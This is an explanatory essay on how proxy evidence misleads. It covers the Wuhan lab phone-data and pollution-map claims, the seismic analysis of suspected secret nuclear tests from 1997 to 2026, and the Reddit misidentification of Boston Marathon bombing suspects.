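A month before the car-park study appeared, NBC News obtained a document about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a laboratory that studies bat coronaviruses. According to *Report says cellphone data suggests October shutdown at Wuhan lab* (Dilanian, Arrow and colleagues, 2020), the document used commercial location data that showed no phones in a high-security part of the institute from 7 to 24 October 2019. The document cited this as evidence of a "hazardous event" between 6 and 11 October, followed by a shutdown, and said this supported the theory that the virus had escaped from the institute. It also cited a lack of phone signals on a nearby highway between 14 and 19 October as evidence of roadblocks, and claimed that the institute had cancelled a conference planned for November.

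Ten days later The Daily Beast's *Busted* identified the source as the Multi-Agency Collaboration Environment (MACE), part of the defence contractor Sierra Nevada, and criticised the report in detail with the help of outside analysts. The data came from at most seven phones, and in most months from two or fewer. Jeffrey Lewis, who studies weapons proliferation using open sources, pointed out that the same data showed no phones in March and April 2019, which by the report's reasoning would mean there had been an accident that spring too.

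Data from so few phones is useless for this purpose because all of them can go unrecorded by chance. Suppose each phone has a 1 in 5 chance of leaving no record in a given fortnight because its owner is ill, is on holiday or has changed handsets. If their absences are independent, two such phones will both be missing in 1 fortnight in 25, or about once a year. If the data had covered 200 phones, a fortnight with no records would have been extraordinary. A Dutch virologist who visited one of the institute's facilities that November told NBC that this facility alone had between 200 and 300 staff.

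The October gap also began during Golden Week, a national holiday, which could explain its start but not its whole length. Satellite images showed a highway near the laboratory close to completion, so road works could explain any roadblocks. An image from 17 October, in the middle of the supposed shutdown, showed vehicles in the laboratory's car park and on the road beside it. Another company's image, from 15 October, showed traffic on the road to the north.

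The conference had gone ahead. Nick Waters of Bellingcat, an open-source investigation group, took only minutes to find a Facebook post by a Pakistani scientist who had attended and taken selfies there. NBC had also seen a second version of the report with a note that the conference had taken place, but found no other changes. The report kept its conclusion even though one of its main pieces of evidence was wrong.

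By then the report had reached several congressional committees, and MACE had briefed members of the Senate Armed Services Committee. Senator Marco Rubio had tweeted that a dramatic drop in phone activity near the laboratory, compared with the previous 18 months, would strongly indicate an incident. This was the right comparison, but those 18 months included the spring of 2019, when the phones had also been silent. American intelligence agencies had already checked similar reports against their own data and satellite images and called them "inconclusive".

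The agencies' later verdict was harsher. In an annex to the US Intelligence Community's *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*, which used information up to August 2021, they called MACE's method "insightful" but criticised its small data set and lack of rigour, and said their own information directly contradicted some of the findings. This judgement carries weight because the agencies had sources that journalists lacked. It also didn't depend on rejecting the theory the phone report was meant to prove, since one agency thought a laboratory accident was the most likely origin of the pandemic.

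Some commentators nevertheless combined the phone claim with the car-park claim. National Review asked whether busy hospitals in mid-October might fit with the missing phones. In August 2021 Robert Redfield, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, wrote in the Wall Street Journal that a Harvard study had found a shutdown of traffic around the laboratory. VICE pointed out that the Harvard paper never mentioned the laboratory and that the finding came from the contractor. The dates of the two claims also conflict, since an accident in October could not have filled hospital car parks in August.

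### Sulphur dioxide over the city

The pollution map came first, in February 2020, when Wuhan was under lockdown and there were rumours that its crematoria were running day and night. On 8 February an anonymous Twitter account posted images from Windy.com, a weather forecasting site, that showed a dense cloud of sulphur dioxide near the city. The poster suggested that the source might be a power station, burning rubbish or carcasses, or human bodies being burned in numbers far above the official death toll. British tabloids concentrated on the bodies. According to Full Fact's *These aren't satellite images and they don't show evidence of mass cremations*, The Sun's headline used the phrase "chilling satellite pics".

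The map on Windy showed a forecast from GEOS-5, a NASA computer model of the atmosphere, not satellite observations. The model starts with a fixed list of how much sulphur dioxide known sources such as power stations usually emit, and calculates how wind and weather will spread it. NASA's *How the Coronavirus Is (and Is Not) Affecting the Environment* explains that the model used no current observations of the gas. The map would have looked the same whether Wuhan had burned thousands of bodies that week or none, so it provided no evidence about cremations.

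The high reading was ordinary, and anyone could have found this out. Cereceda (2020), in *Debunked*, looked up the same model's output for a date picked at random, 14 February 2019, and found 1,583 micrograms per cubic metre over Wuhan, higher than the figure of about 1,300 that caused alarm a year later. Snopes noted that the hotspot lay directly over the Wuhan Iron & Steel Company, the sort of source that an emissions inventory includes.

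China's environment ministry replied that monitors on the ground had recorded between 4 and 8 micrograms. These figures came from the accused government, but Nickolay Krotkov of NASA also told Lead Stories' *Fake News* (2020) that real satellite measurements showed no significant increase over the region. Satellites can miss small sources, so some extra cremations remain possible, but they would have detected a cloud like the one on the map. The model also overestimated pollution in Beijing, where nobody was alleging mass cremations. China Daily reported that it forecast an average of 212 micrograms at one station on a day when instruments there measured about 15. An Italian chemist estimated that Wuhan would have had to burn some 30 million bodies, more than twice its population, to reach the levels on the map.

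After Full Fact asked for corrections, The Sun and the Express deleted their articles, and the Daily Mail and Metro corrected theirs.

### Proxies without a baseline

A proxy reading means little until somebody knows how often it reaches the same level when nothing is wrong. That record of ordinary variation is the baseline. The car-park study did have one of a kind, but it allowed only for the day of the week. It did not separate an epidemic from a seasonal rise, a growing number of cars or a new parking area. A better baseline compares the change in the suspect place with the change elsewhere:

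excess = (Wuhan 2019 − Wuhan 2018) − (other cities 2019 − other cities 2018)

with every figure taken from the same season. The first bracket removes whatever is normal for Wuhan at that time of year, and the second removes whatever changed everywhere. For "symptom of diarrhoea", which rose nationwide in August 2019, little or no excess would remain.

This calculation can't rule out an innocent local cause, such as highway construction or a sporting event. Investigators have to list such causes and check what evidence each would produce. Nsoesie and colleagues did this for one such cause, the Military World Games that Wuhan hosted that October, and answered that the searches had begun to rise weeks before the opening. MACE's analysts could have done the same with a calendar and a satellite image. A road has few phones on it whether it was closed for construction or after an accident, but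 only an emergency at the laboratory would also have kept its staff away, and their cars were there.

Looking for early signs after a disaster also makes it easier to mistake coincidence for evidence. By 2020 everyone knew which city to study and roughly which months, and there were hundreds of possible proxies to try. Suppose each has a 5% chance of looking abnormal in a given autumn for reasons unrelated to an outbreak. Someone who checks 20 independent proxies then has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one that looks abnormal. If they publish only that one, a likely coincidence will look like a discovery. Chen and colleagues illustrated this with a parody in which they shifted American searches for "shortness of breath" by 28 days and obtained a correlation of 0.96 with COVID-19 deaths.

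Chen and colleagues preferred a study by Wang and colleagues that tracked many terms on the Chinese social network WeChat, including "SARS" and its everyday Chinese name. Those terms surged in December 2019, close to when the first confirmed patients fell ill, and showed no noticeable spike in November. Such data can still miss a handful of early infections.

### Questions the failures leave open

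The failure of these three claims does not show how the pandemic began. In the 2021 assessment, four American agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured infection from an animal, with low confidence. One agency favoured a laboratory incident, with moderate confidence, and analysts at three others had not settled on either explanation. In January 2025 the CIA came to favour a research-related origin, also with low confidence, and told CBS News that both explanations remained plausible.

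It also does not clear Chinese officials of withholding information. The 2021 assessment found that Beijing had resisted sharing information and limited a WHO team's access to sites in China. WHO complained that it could not obtain complete raw data on the earliest patients, which Chinese officials said they could not release for privacy reasons. People had good reason to distrust the official death toll in February 2020, since Wuhan raised its count by 50% in April, but the sulphur dioxide map gave them no information about the number of deaths.

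Withholding records is also weak evidence of what they contain. The American agencies judged that Chinese officials probably had not known of the virus before the outbreak, and that Beijing was obstructive partly because it was itself unsure where an investigation might lead. A government in that position might refuse access whether the virus came from a market or a laboratory.

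## Suspected secret nuclear tests, 1997 to 2026

Seismologists can compare a suspicious tremor with decades of recordings of ordinary earthquakes and known nuclear explosions, whereas the people who inferred hidden events in Wuhan from car parks and phone signals had almost no record of what was normal there. Seismologists used their recordings to show that suspected tests in Russia in 1997 and Iran in 2024 were earthquakes. They still disagree about a possible North Korean test in 2010, and the public evidence for a Chinese test in 2020 is inconclusive.

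Many of the recordings come from the International Monitoring System, the sensor network set up under the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO (2026), counts 307 certified facilities out of 337 planned. They record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and the air, and radioactive material in the atmosphere. The network can currently identify nuclear explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. The CTBTO supplies the data to governments, which decide what caused an event.

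### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Seismologists start with the location. An earthquake or explosion sends out P-waves, which compress rock along their direction of travel, and slower S-waves, which move it from side to side. The delay between their arrivals grows by roughly a second for every 10 kilometres travelled, so recordings from several stations show where the waves started. Depth would be just as useful, because nobody can set off a bomb 10 kilometres down, but it is hard to measure for small events, so agencies often enter a standard figure such as 10 kilometres.

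The relative strength of P-waves and S-waves helps to identify the source. An explosion pushes outwards on the surrounding rock and produces strong P-waves, whereas an earthquake is a slip along a fault and produces strong S-waves. In *Evaluation of a Seismic Event, 12 May 2010, in North Korea*, Kim, Richards and colleagues measured the ratio of P-wave to S-wave strength for 12 earthquakes and 12 explosions in north-eastern China and North Korea. At frequencies of 6 to 9 hertz, the ratio averaged about 0.6 for the earthquakes and 3.2 for the explosions. It also depends on the rock the waves pass through, so the best comparison is with known events from the same area, recorded at the same station.

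Old recordings can also reveal events too weak for anyone to see. In a method called cross-correlation, a computer slides the recording of a known test along later data from the same station and looks for a match. It works best when the new event is within a kilometre or two of the known test.

If the event was an explosion, its magnitude gives a rough idea of its yield, the energy it released. Kim and colleagues quote a formula that Bowers and colleagues proposed in 2001 for Novaya Zemlya, Russia's Arctic test site:

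magnitude = 4.25 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*

where *Y* is the yield in kilotonnes of TNT. American officials gave a magnitude of 2.75 for the suspected Chinese test. Subtracting 4.25 leaves −1.5, and dividing by 0.75 gives −2, so *Y* is 10⁻² kilotonnes, or 10 tonnes.

This figure is rough because Bowers and colleagues stated the formula for yields of at least 1 kilotonne, at a different site. The formula gives about 22 tonnes for magnitude 3, while *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty* (Richards and Kim, 1997) gives about 50. Both figures assume that the bomb is in close contact with the rock. A state can weaken the signal by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity, which seismologists call decoupling. Richards and Kim estimated that a fully decoupled test of a few kilotonnes might register only magnitude 3, but would need a cavity of more than 100,000 cubic metres.

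### The Kara Sea, August 1997

On 16 August 1997 a tremor of about magnitude 3.5 occurred near Novaya Zemlya. A prototype of the treaty's data centre, then in Virginia, located it automatically about an hour later. The Washington Times first reported in late August that American officials suspected a Russian test, according to the Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997). Spokesmen for the State and Defense departments said the event had "explosive characteristics".

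The officials had some reason for suspicion because, according to the CIA, Russia had carried out experiments related to nuclear weapons at Novaya Zemlya that same month. But the tremor came from the Kara Sea, at least 100 kilometres from the test site, according to Ringdal (1997), reporting for Norwegian seismologists. The water there is about 400 metres deep, and Richards and Kim argued that nobody could have tested a bomb under it without a vast drilling operation or other detectable traces.

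The treaty network's nearest station, in northern Norway, was out of action that day. Richards and Kim instead used data from a research station in northern Finland that had also recorded a Soviet test in 1990. The delay between P-waves and S-waves was about eight seconds longer for the 1997 tremor than for the 1990 test, so the two could not have come from the same place. The tremor's P-waves were also relatively weak, as in an earthquake. A small aftershock followed about four hours later, and small nuclear explosions at Novaya Zemlya would not produce detectable aftershocks.

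American officials were still calling the event "unresolved" in late September. The data centre's director had the Pentagon's approval to present its analysis to about 200 specialists that month, but then lost permission. President Clinton had just sent the treaty to the Senate, and some critics were citing the tremor as proof that nobody could verify compliance with it. Richards and Kim concluded instead that seismologists could monitor the Russian site down to magnitude 3 or lower.

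On 4 November the CIA announced that an independent panel had found the event was almost certainly not nuclear. The panel added that seismic data alone could not show with certainty whether it was an earthquake or an explosion. Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, had already said there was a strong consensus among experts in four countries that it was a small earthquake. The event's location makes the panel's caution harder to defend. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia's atomic energy minister had said as early as 29 August that the event was an ordinary earthquake about 100 kilometres from the test site. Outsiders could check the location he gave, and it was correct.

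### North Korea, May 2010

The first evidence for a suspected North Korean nuclear test in 2010 was radioactivity. *Radionuclide Evidence for Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in North Korea in April/May 2010* (De Geer, 2012) reported that four stations in South Korea, Japan and Russia had detected radioactive xenon, barium or lanthanum that May, in air that had passed over North Korea a few days earlier. North Korea had announced tests in 2006 and 2009 but none in 2010.

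De Geer, who worked at Sweden's defence research agency, based his argument on barium-140, which forms when xenon-140 decays. Xenon-140 is a gas with a half-life of 13.6 seconds. The stations found none of the iodine or tellurium that usually accompanies a reactor accident, so De Geer inferred that xenon had escaped almost at once through something that held back other materials, and had then turned into barium in the open air. A small underground explosion could do this, because the rock would trap most of the debris. Barium-140 decays to lanthanum-140 at a known rate, and De Geer used the ratio of the two on a filter in Okinawa to date the event to 10 or 11 May.

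The xenon readings fitted less well. To explain them, De Geer proposed two explosions about a month apart in the same chamber, neither of which seismometers had detected. Jeffrey Lewis, in *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate* (Lewis, 2015), called this scenario extraordinarily artificial. Wright (2013), in *Low-Yield Nuclear Testing by North Korea in May 2010*, modelled the winds and the xenon and found that a single explosion could have produced the readings. De Geer agreed, and in *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate* (De Geer, 2015) he called the two-test scenario his biggest mistake.

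Seismologists then looked for the explosion. De Geer had assumed that a test of up to 50 tonnes could go unnoticed. In *Seismological Constraints on Proposed Low-Yield Nuclear Testing*, Schaff, Kim and Richards (2012) searched five days of data from a station in north-eastern China for signals matching those of the 2006 and 2009 tests. They found none and concluded that no well-coupled explosion above about 1 tonne took place near the test site on those days. Richards told Columbia University's State of the Planet (2012) that a false alarm about a nuclear test could start a war.

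In 2015 two other seismologists, Miao Zhang and Lianxing Wen, found a tremor near the test site at 00:08:45 universal time on 12 May 2010. The period that Schaff and colleagues searched had ended about nine minutes before it. The tremor had a magnitude of about 1.4, and its signals were some 300 times weaker than those of North Korea's small first test. Zhang and Wen identified it as a nuclear explosion of about 2.9 tonnes.

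Kim and colleagues disagreed. They obtained recordings from a temporary network of stations near the border, which Zhang and Wen had not used, and located the tremor 4 to 10 kilometres from the 2009 test. Using a formula derived from the P-wave and S-wave strengths of their 24 known events, they classified the tremor as an earthquake. They got the same result using Zhang and Wen's published measurements.

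The main weakness of this work was that the formula came from a station with no usable recording of the tremor, so Kim and colleagues had to assume that it would work elsewhere. When they tried it on another temporary network, it classified every earthquake correctly but mistook two explosions for earthquakes, which they blamed on poor data. They wrote that they did not have rigorous evidence of an earthquake, only more data and a more objective analysis than Zhang and Wen had.

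*Reexamination confirming additional seismic evidence* (2025) reanalysed recordings from the same border network and reached the opposite conclusion, that the tremor was a small explosion. It places the tremor within 2 kilometres of the 2009 test. It also reports that the differences between earthquakes and explosions vary from station to station, so each station needs its own comparison. If that is right, it undermines the assumption Kim and colleagues relied on.

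Small earthquakes are far more common than secret tests, which makes an earthquake more likely, but De Geer's reading of the barium, if correct, is evidence for an explosion. Kim and colleagues' formula includes neither the base rate nor the barium, and assumes that an earthquake and an explosion are equally likely before considering the evidence.

Other evidence has not decided the matter. Wit and Ahn (2015), in *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate Continues*, found satellite images of the site inconclusive. They also noted that a North Korean announcement of successful nuclear fusion, which De Geer had cited in support, came more than seven hours before the tremor. The case for a test is stronger than it was in 2012, since there is now a candidate tremor and a simpler explanation of the xenon. But seismologists who have analysed the same recordings still disagree about whether the tremor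 was an explosion or an earthquake, and if it was an earthquake, the barium would still need explaining.

### Semnan, October 2024

An earthquake of magnitude 4.5 struck Iran's Semnan province at 19:15 universal time on 5 October 2024. Iran had fired missiles at Israel four days earlier, and many people expected Israel to retaliate. *The propagation of seismic waves, misinformation, and disinformation* (Fernando, Maguire and colleagues, 2025) analysed both the earthquake and the rumours about it. The researchers found that the first post on X about the earthquake appeared at 19:26. By 19:32 a user had called the earthquake an Israeli strike, and at 19:38, 23 minutes after it struck, another called it a nuclear test.

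The recordings showed an ordinary earthquake. Fernando and colleagues used surface waves from 22 stations to work out how the rock had moved, and found that one block had slid up over another along a gently sloping fault. This movement is common in Iran, where two tectonic plates are converging, and very different from the outward push of an explosion. The ratio of P-waves to S-waves was less clear, because 1.17 is towards the high end for an earthquake, but other earthquakes in the area had also shown high or variable ratios. Applying a threshold from another region might have led to a false alarm.

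The people who posted seismic data as proof of a test made more basic mistakes. Within a day, many had shared a recording from a station in Armenia that showed a different, local event about seven hours earlier. Some claimed that the recording had no compressional wave (P-wave) and that this indicated a bomb, but it did have one, and an explosion would have produced a strong one. Others misread the standard depth of 10 kilometres as too shallow for an earthquake or as a sign of a very advanced weapons programme.

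The rumour also led to a false earthquake alert in Israel. The European-Mediterranean Seismological Centre runs software that treats a surge of online searches and posts about earthquakes as a sign that people have felt one. News from Iran seems to have set off such a surge in Israel, and at 19:36 the centre posted an automatic alert for Tel Aviv, marked as unverified. Some users then linked the two "events", describing them as attacks or nuclear explosions. The alert received more than 140,000 views, while the correction the centre posted 15 minutes later received fewer than 20,000.

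Most of this looks like error, but some accounts posted the story under logos that closely resembled those of the BBC and other news organisations, which Fernando and colleagues considered strong evidence of deliberate deception. One of the most widely shared posts with the wrong recording came from an account that journalists had linked to pro-Russian disinformation. The original misreading could still have been honest, even if some people who spread it did not care whether it was true. A later rumour, of a radiation leak at Kirana Hills in Pakistan, also began during a military crisis.

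On 7 October, the CTBTO released data from more than 25 stations and reported that the signals matched earlier earthquakes in the region, according to the Arms Control Association. Iran also denied the rumour. Persian-language news outlets generally got the story right because they interviewed local seismologists, while many English-language outlets repeated the speculation without consulting an expert.

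### Lop Nur, June 2020

On 6 February 2026, at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, the American official Thomas DiNanno accused China of conducting secret nuclear tests and preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. In 2019 the State Department had reported concerns about activity at Lop Nur, China's test site, but had not directly accused China of breaking its treaty obligations.

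On 17 February, DiNanno's colleague Christopher Yeaw gave more details, describing a magnitude 2.75 event on 22 June 2020 that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded from about 450 miles (720 kilometres) away (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). Yeaw said it came from Lop Nur and was very unlikely to be anything but an explosion. NDTV's *How A 2020 Tremor Through Central Asia Unmasked China's Nuclear Secrets* adds DiNanno's claim that China used decoupling to hide it.

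Decoupling would reconcile the weak signal with the yields DiNanno mentioned. The formula gives 10 tonnes for a well-coupled explosion of this magnitude. Richards and Kim's figures imply that full decoupling can hide a yield about 60 times larger, or about 600 tonnes. But that calculation shows only that such a test is possible, since a small earthquake could have the same magnitude. The ratio of P-waves to S-waves would be better evidence. Kim and colleagues note that decoupled explosions usually have even higher ratios than well-coupled ones, so a clear recording should help to test the American claim.

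Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, confirmed that its network had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart on 22 June. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and he said that the data alone could not establish their cause with confidence. The coordinates he gave are almost 60 kilometres apart, though locations from such weak signals can be very inaccurate. The short interval could fit two earthquakes, or an explosion followed by the collapse of the cavity it created.

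*Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that satellite images neither supported nor disproved the accusation. The researchers also searched geological databases and found no event at the site. The nearest candidate was a magnitude 4.1 earthquake about 200 kilometres away, more than an hour after the signals in Kazakhstan. The lack of a database record is weak evidence against a test, because the search missed two events that the CTBTO had recorded that day.

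China denied the accusation, and its embassy in Washington called it political manipulation. The United States had a possible motive for making it, as President Trump was preparing to expand the American nuclear arsenal. That is a reason to ask for good evidence, but it doesn't make the accusation false. American agencies may also have intelligence that they cannot publish. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from the Polish research institute PISM, cites a 2020 State Department complaint that China had blocked the CTBTO's access to data from its seismic sensors, though an innocent government might also withhold such data. The evidence made public in February 2026 is compatible with a small test but is not enough to show that one took place.

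### Open records and their limits

The size of the event largely explains why some cases were settled and others were not. Each unit of magnitude is a tenfold change in signal strength, so the Semnan earthquake produced waves more than 50 times stronger than those from the 2020 event. Many stations recorded the Semnan earthquake clearly, and seismologists could compare it with known earthquakes nearby.

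Open data allowed people outside government to make such comparisons. The world has more than 10,000 seismic stations, mostly for earthquake research, and one of these made up for the failed Norwegian station in 1997. American officials could delay accepting the result but could not stop Richards and Kim from publishing the waveforms. Zhang and Wen's recordings, by contrast, were not public, so Kim and colleagues had to read the values off a printed graph.

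Experts who share data can still disagree, as the two analyses of the North Korean border network show, but they can find the source of the disagreement. In this case, they can test whether a formula from one station works at another by collecting border station records of more known earthquakes and explosions. Outside experts can't check a classified intelligence assessment this way.

For the smallest events, even good recordings may not be enough to identify the cause, so the treaty provides for on-site inspections. Inspectors could look for radioactive gas seeping from the ground, which can persist for months after a test. But inspections are allowed only once the treaty is in force, and it still lacks ratification by nine of the 44 states that must ratify it, including China and the United States.

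## The Reddit search for the Boston Marathon bombers

On 15 April 2013, two bombs went off near the finish line of the Boston Marathon, killing three people and injuring more than 260. Over the next four days, thousands of volunteers tried to identify the bombers from photographs. Many of them were on Reddit, a site made up of discussion forums that users run. The volunteers accused several innocent men and identified neither bomber.

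### Men with bags

On 16 April a Reddit user opened a forum called r/findbostonbombers, which had more than 3,000 members a day later. The FBI had released images of the remains of a bag thought to have held one of the bombs. Users compared its straps, buckles and tags with those on bags in pictures of the crowd, according to Good Morning America.

Reddit users also picked people out on much weaker grounds. BBC News' *Boston bombing* reports that one caption cited a man "not looking at the race" as evidence. Users gave the suspects nicknames such as Green Hat Guy and Blue Duffel Bag Guy, then rushed to identify them. Threats filled some of the social media profiles they found.

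"Blue Robe Man" was Salaheddin Barhoum, a teenager in a blue tracksuit top whose shoulder bag seemed to sag under something heavy. On 18 April the New York Post put a photograph of him and another spectator, Yassine Zaimi, on its front page under the headline "Bag Men". The Post wrote in the sub-headline that federal agents were looking for them, but in the story that there was no direct evidence against them. According to court documents cited in ABA Journal's *NY Post settles defamation suit over 'Bag Men' headline*, both had gone to the police voluntarily hours before the paper appeared, and officers had questioned them, told them they were not suspects and let them go. The two men sued, and the Post settled on undisclosed terms.

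The pictures had circulated on Reddit first, but the Post may not have taken the story from there. The newspaper told the court that it had relied on an email from a law enforcement source, according to WBUR's *New York Post Wants Judge To Dismiss Libel Lawsuit From 'Bag Men'* (2014). If that is true, an official is partly to blame for the front page.

Shortly after five that afternoon, the FBI published photographs of two suspects, later identified as the brothers Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev. Talking Points Memo's *FBI* reported that the agent in charge asked the public to disregard all other pictures, which he said created "undue work" for investigators. According to Daily Dot, an FBI spokesperson later said that the online speculation had played a part in the decision to publish. *When crowdsourcing goes wrong* (Hern, 2013) pointed out that none of Reddit's searches had picked out either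 brother.

### A missing student

Sunil Tripathi, a 22-year-old student at Brown University, had been missing since 16 March, and his family had publicised his photograph widely. About two and a half hours after the FBI released its grainy pictures, Twitter users, including a former schoolmate, began saying that he looked like the second suspect. A Reddit thread asked whether he was "Marathon Bomber #2". Another user replied, "Leave the missing guy alone", according to Nextgov's *How Reddit Fueled the Scanner-Happy Media to Out Innocent Boston 'Suspects'*.

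That evening, the family received abusive messages and calls. According to Mother Jones' *My Innocent Brother Was Made Into a Bombing Suspect* (2013), at about 10 p.m. they took down the Facebook page they had made to help find Tripathi, and they contacted the FBI. They feared that he might read the messages and harm himself. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Poisoning the Well* describes how people then took the page's removal as a sign that the family had recognised him in the FBI's pictures. But the removal was no evidence of guilt, because a family would be just as likely to remove a page full of abuse if he were innocent.

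During the night the Tsarnaevs killed a police officer and fought a gun battle with other officers in Watertown, near Boston. Many people followed the chase on police radio online, and some posted what they heard to Reddit. At 2:43 a.m. on 19 April, a Twitter user falsely wrote that Boston police had identified the suspects as "Mike Mulugeta" and Sunil Tripathi. CJR's *A closer look at the man wrongfully accused* (2015) explains that an officer had said "M as in Mike, Mulugeta" to spell out the surname of someone unconnected with the bombing. Nobody on the police radio had mentioned Tripathi.

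The hacker network Anonymous, a BuzzFeed reporter and Luke Russert of NBC all repeated the claim. Reporters from the Associated Press, CNN, Bloomberg and Reuters telephoned the family, and Tripathi's sister Sangeeta had 58 missed calls between 3 and 4 a.m. In one voicemail, a reporter stated as fact that her brother had been identified on the police scanner as a potential suspect. The family could not have known whom the police suspected. To check what the police had supposedly said, reporters needed to ask the police or listen to a recording.

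Early that morning Pete Williams of NBC reported that Tripathi was not a suspect, and shortly before 6:40 a.m. the FBI and news organisations named the Tsarnaevs. On 22 April Erik Martin, Reddit's general manager, apologised for "online witch hunts and dangerous speculation", in a statement that GBH (2013) reproduced. Three days later, Rhode Island health officials confirmed that a body recovered from the Providence River was Tripathi's. He had died by suicide on 16 March, a month before the bombing.

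The moderators of r/findbostonbombers had banned posting personal information about suspects before official confirmation. But Martin said in BuzzFeed News' *Reddit Apologizes For "Fueling Online Witch Hunts"* that the main thread naming Tripathi was in a different forum, so closing r/findbostonbombers would not have protected him.

### The rumour and its corrections on Twitter

In *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes*, Starbird, Maddock and colleagues (2014) measured how the accusation against Sunil Tripathi spread on Twitter. They collected about 10.6 million tweets containing "boston", "marathon", "bomb", "blast" or "explosion", and found 29,416 that mentioned "Sunil" or "Tripathi". They labeled each distinct tweet by hand as misinformation, a correction or something else, and gave its copies the same label. The accusation appeared in 22,819 tweets, about five times the 4,485 that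 contained a correction.

Until 2 a.m., people posted one to three tweets a minute linking Tripathi to the bombing. Between 2:40 and 3 a.m., as the scanner claim spread, the number of false tweets per ten minutes rose from 40 to 4,690.

Maddock, Starbird and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Online Rumoring Behavior Using Multi-Dimensional Signatures*, found that the tweets also shifted from speculation to stating the rumour as fact. Of the first 725 tweets, 520 were speculation, but after the scanner claim most asserted that Tripathi was a suspect. People who had seen only a resemblance now thought they had a second, official source. Whoever added Tripathi's name to the scanner report had probably taken it from the earlier speculation, in which case the second source was not independent of the first.

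Accurate corrections appeared quickly. At 3:20 a.m., someone who had been listening to the scanner wrote that it had not named Tripathi. But corrections did not become nearly as common as false tweets until about 5:21, when users were quoting NBC's denial. They overtook the false tweets at 6:48, as the real suspects' names spread. The crowd could therefore spread a reliable correction, but it relied heavily on reporters with sources in the investigation to supply one.

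Twitter users handled this rumour better than some others. A false story that an eight-year-old girl had died while running the marathon appeared in 44 tweets for every correction. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Wake of the Boston Marathon Bombing* (2013) reports another study, by Aditi Gupta and colleagues, of nearly 8 million tweets about the attack. They classed 29% as rumours or fakes, 20% as accurate information and half as opinion, so a tweet that made a factual claim was more likely to be false than true.

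Starbird and colleagues' tweet counts are incomplete because they lost some tweets to outages and to a cap on how many they could collect per second, and they missed any that named Tripathi without using one of their five search words. The counts also don't measure how many readers believed the tweets.

Even critics of the search repeated the invented scanner report. Hern wrote that the police had named Tripathi by mistake. Tapia, LaLone and Kim (2014) found in *Run Amok* that Twitter users' opinion of Reddit turned sharply negative from 19 April. They also wrote that someone had overheard the wrong name on the scanner.

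### What the volunteers contributed

According to TCU Magazine's *Crowdsourcing Can Lead to Solving Crimes with Police*, criminologists Johnny Nhan, Laura Huey and Ryan Broll sorted the top-voted comments from each Reddit thread they studied into 20 themes. They concentrated on comments about the investigation.

Some users had relevant knowledge. One with a military background explained how someone could have made the bombs by hand, and others contributed details about the rubber in a triggering mechanism and a suspect's hat. But the researchers counted only 16 apparent experts. In *Digilantism*, written for a university class, Leanna discusses their 2017 paper and objects that this number is hard to interpret without the total number of users. The sample consisted of popular comments, so it is better evidence of what readers saw and approved of than of everything users wrote.

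Nhan and colleagues concluded that the volunteers had neither solved the case nor given the police significant help, according to the abstract reprinted in The Living Library's *Digilantism*. One reason was that the police seldom answered the users, who urged one another to send in tips. The forum therefore had no quick way to learn that officers had cleared someone like Barhoum. The researchers suggested that police officers could act as moderators on such sites. Nhan also said the police had reason to be wary, because they might be legally liable if they endorsed a search and the public found the wrong person.

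Reddit's voting system could not make up for the lack of answers. Readers upvote comments they find interesting or persuasive, and during the search they usually had no more evidence than the commenters.

### The look-alike fallacy

A striking resemblance to a photograph can be very weak evidence. Suppose that 1 man in 10,000 would pass for the person in a blurred picture, and that 500,000 men are possible candidates:

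500,000 × 1/10,000 = 50 men who fit by chance

If the culprit is also among the candidates and there is no other evidence, a man who fits has about a 1 in 51, or 2%, chance of being the culprit. As with false-alarm rates, it is a mistake to read the 1 in 10,000 chance that an innocent man fits as the chance that a man who fits is innocent.

Tripathi's disappearance made him seem a much stronger match. Even if a bomber was ten times as likely as an innocent man to be missing from home, which is a generous assumption, the odds of guilt would rise only from 1:50 to 1:5, a probability of about 17%. That figure is still too high, because his disappearance was also the reason searchers noticed him. His family was asking strangers to study his photographs, which was not true of most men who looked like the suspect.

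Adding searchers does not solve this problem, because it makes somebody more likely to find a look-alike in the pictures, whether or not anybody finds the culprit. Hern wrote that Reddit's users had no way to tell a needle from "a needle-like piece of hay".

The searchers could have made more use of facts that might rule a man out. One Twitter user objected that Tripathi was 6 feet 2 inches (188 centimetres) tall and that the suspect did not look that tall. If only 1 man in 10 had the suspect's height, a reliable measurement would reduce the 50 chance matches to about five. That would still be too many to justify an accusation, but the measurement would rule out most of the innocent men.

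The earlier search for men with bags was even less likely to identify the right person, because the searchers didn't have a picture of the bomber. If 1 in 50 people in a crowd of 500,000 carried a dark backpack, 10,000 people would fit the description.

### Tasks that suit a crowd

Spectators and businesses did help the investigation by responding to a police appeal for footage. They supplied more than 133,000 photographs and videos, according to Boston magazine's *How the Marathon Bombings Kickstarted the Crowdsourcing of Crime Investigation*. Ed Davis, then Boston's police commissioner, said this material and a description from Jeff Bauman, who had been injured in the attack, ultimately led to the confrontation in Watertown. Investigators could compare images from different cameras and question witnesses before naming anyone, so contributors did not have to judge who looked guilty.

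Crowds can also find people when there is a quick way to check the answer. Scientific American's *Crowdsourcing in Manhunts Can Work* describes the Tag Challenge of 2012, in which teams had 12 hours to find five people playing jewel thieves in five cities, using only a mugshot of each. A team that included the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan won by finding three of the five. It paid people for photographs of the targets and for recruiting other searchers. In 2009, a related team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology located ten red weather balloons across the United States in nine hours to win a contest.

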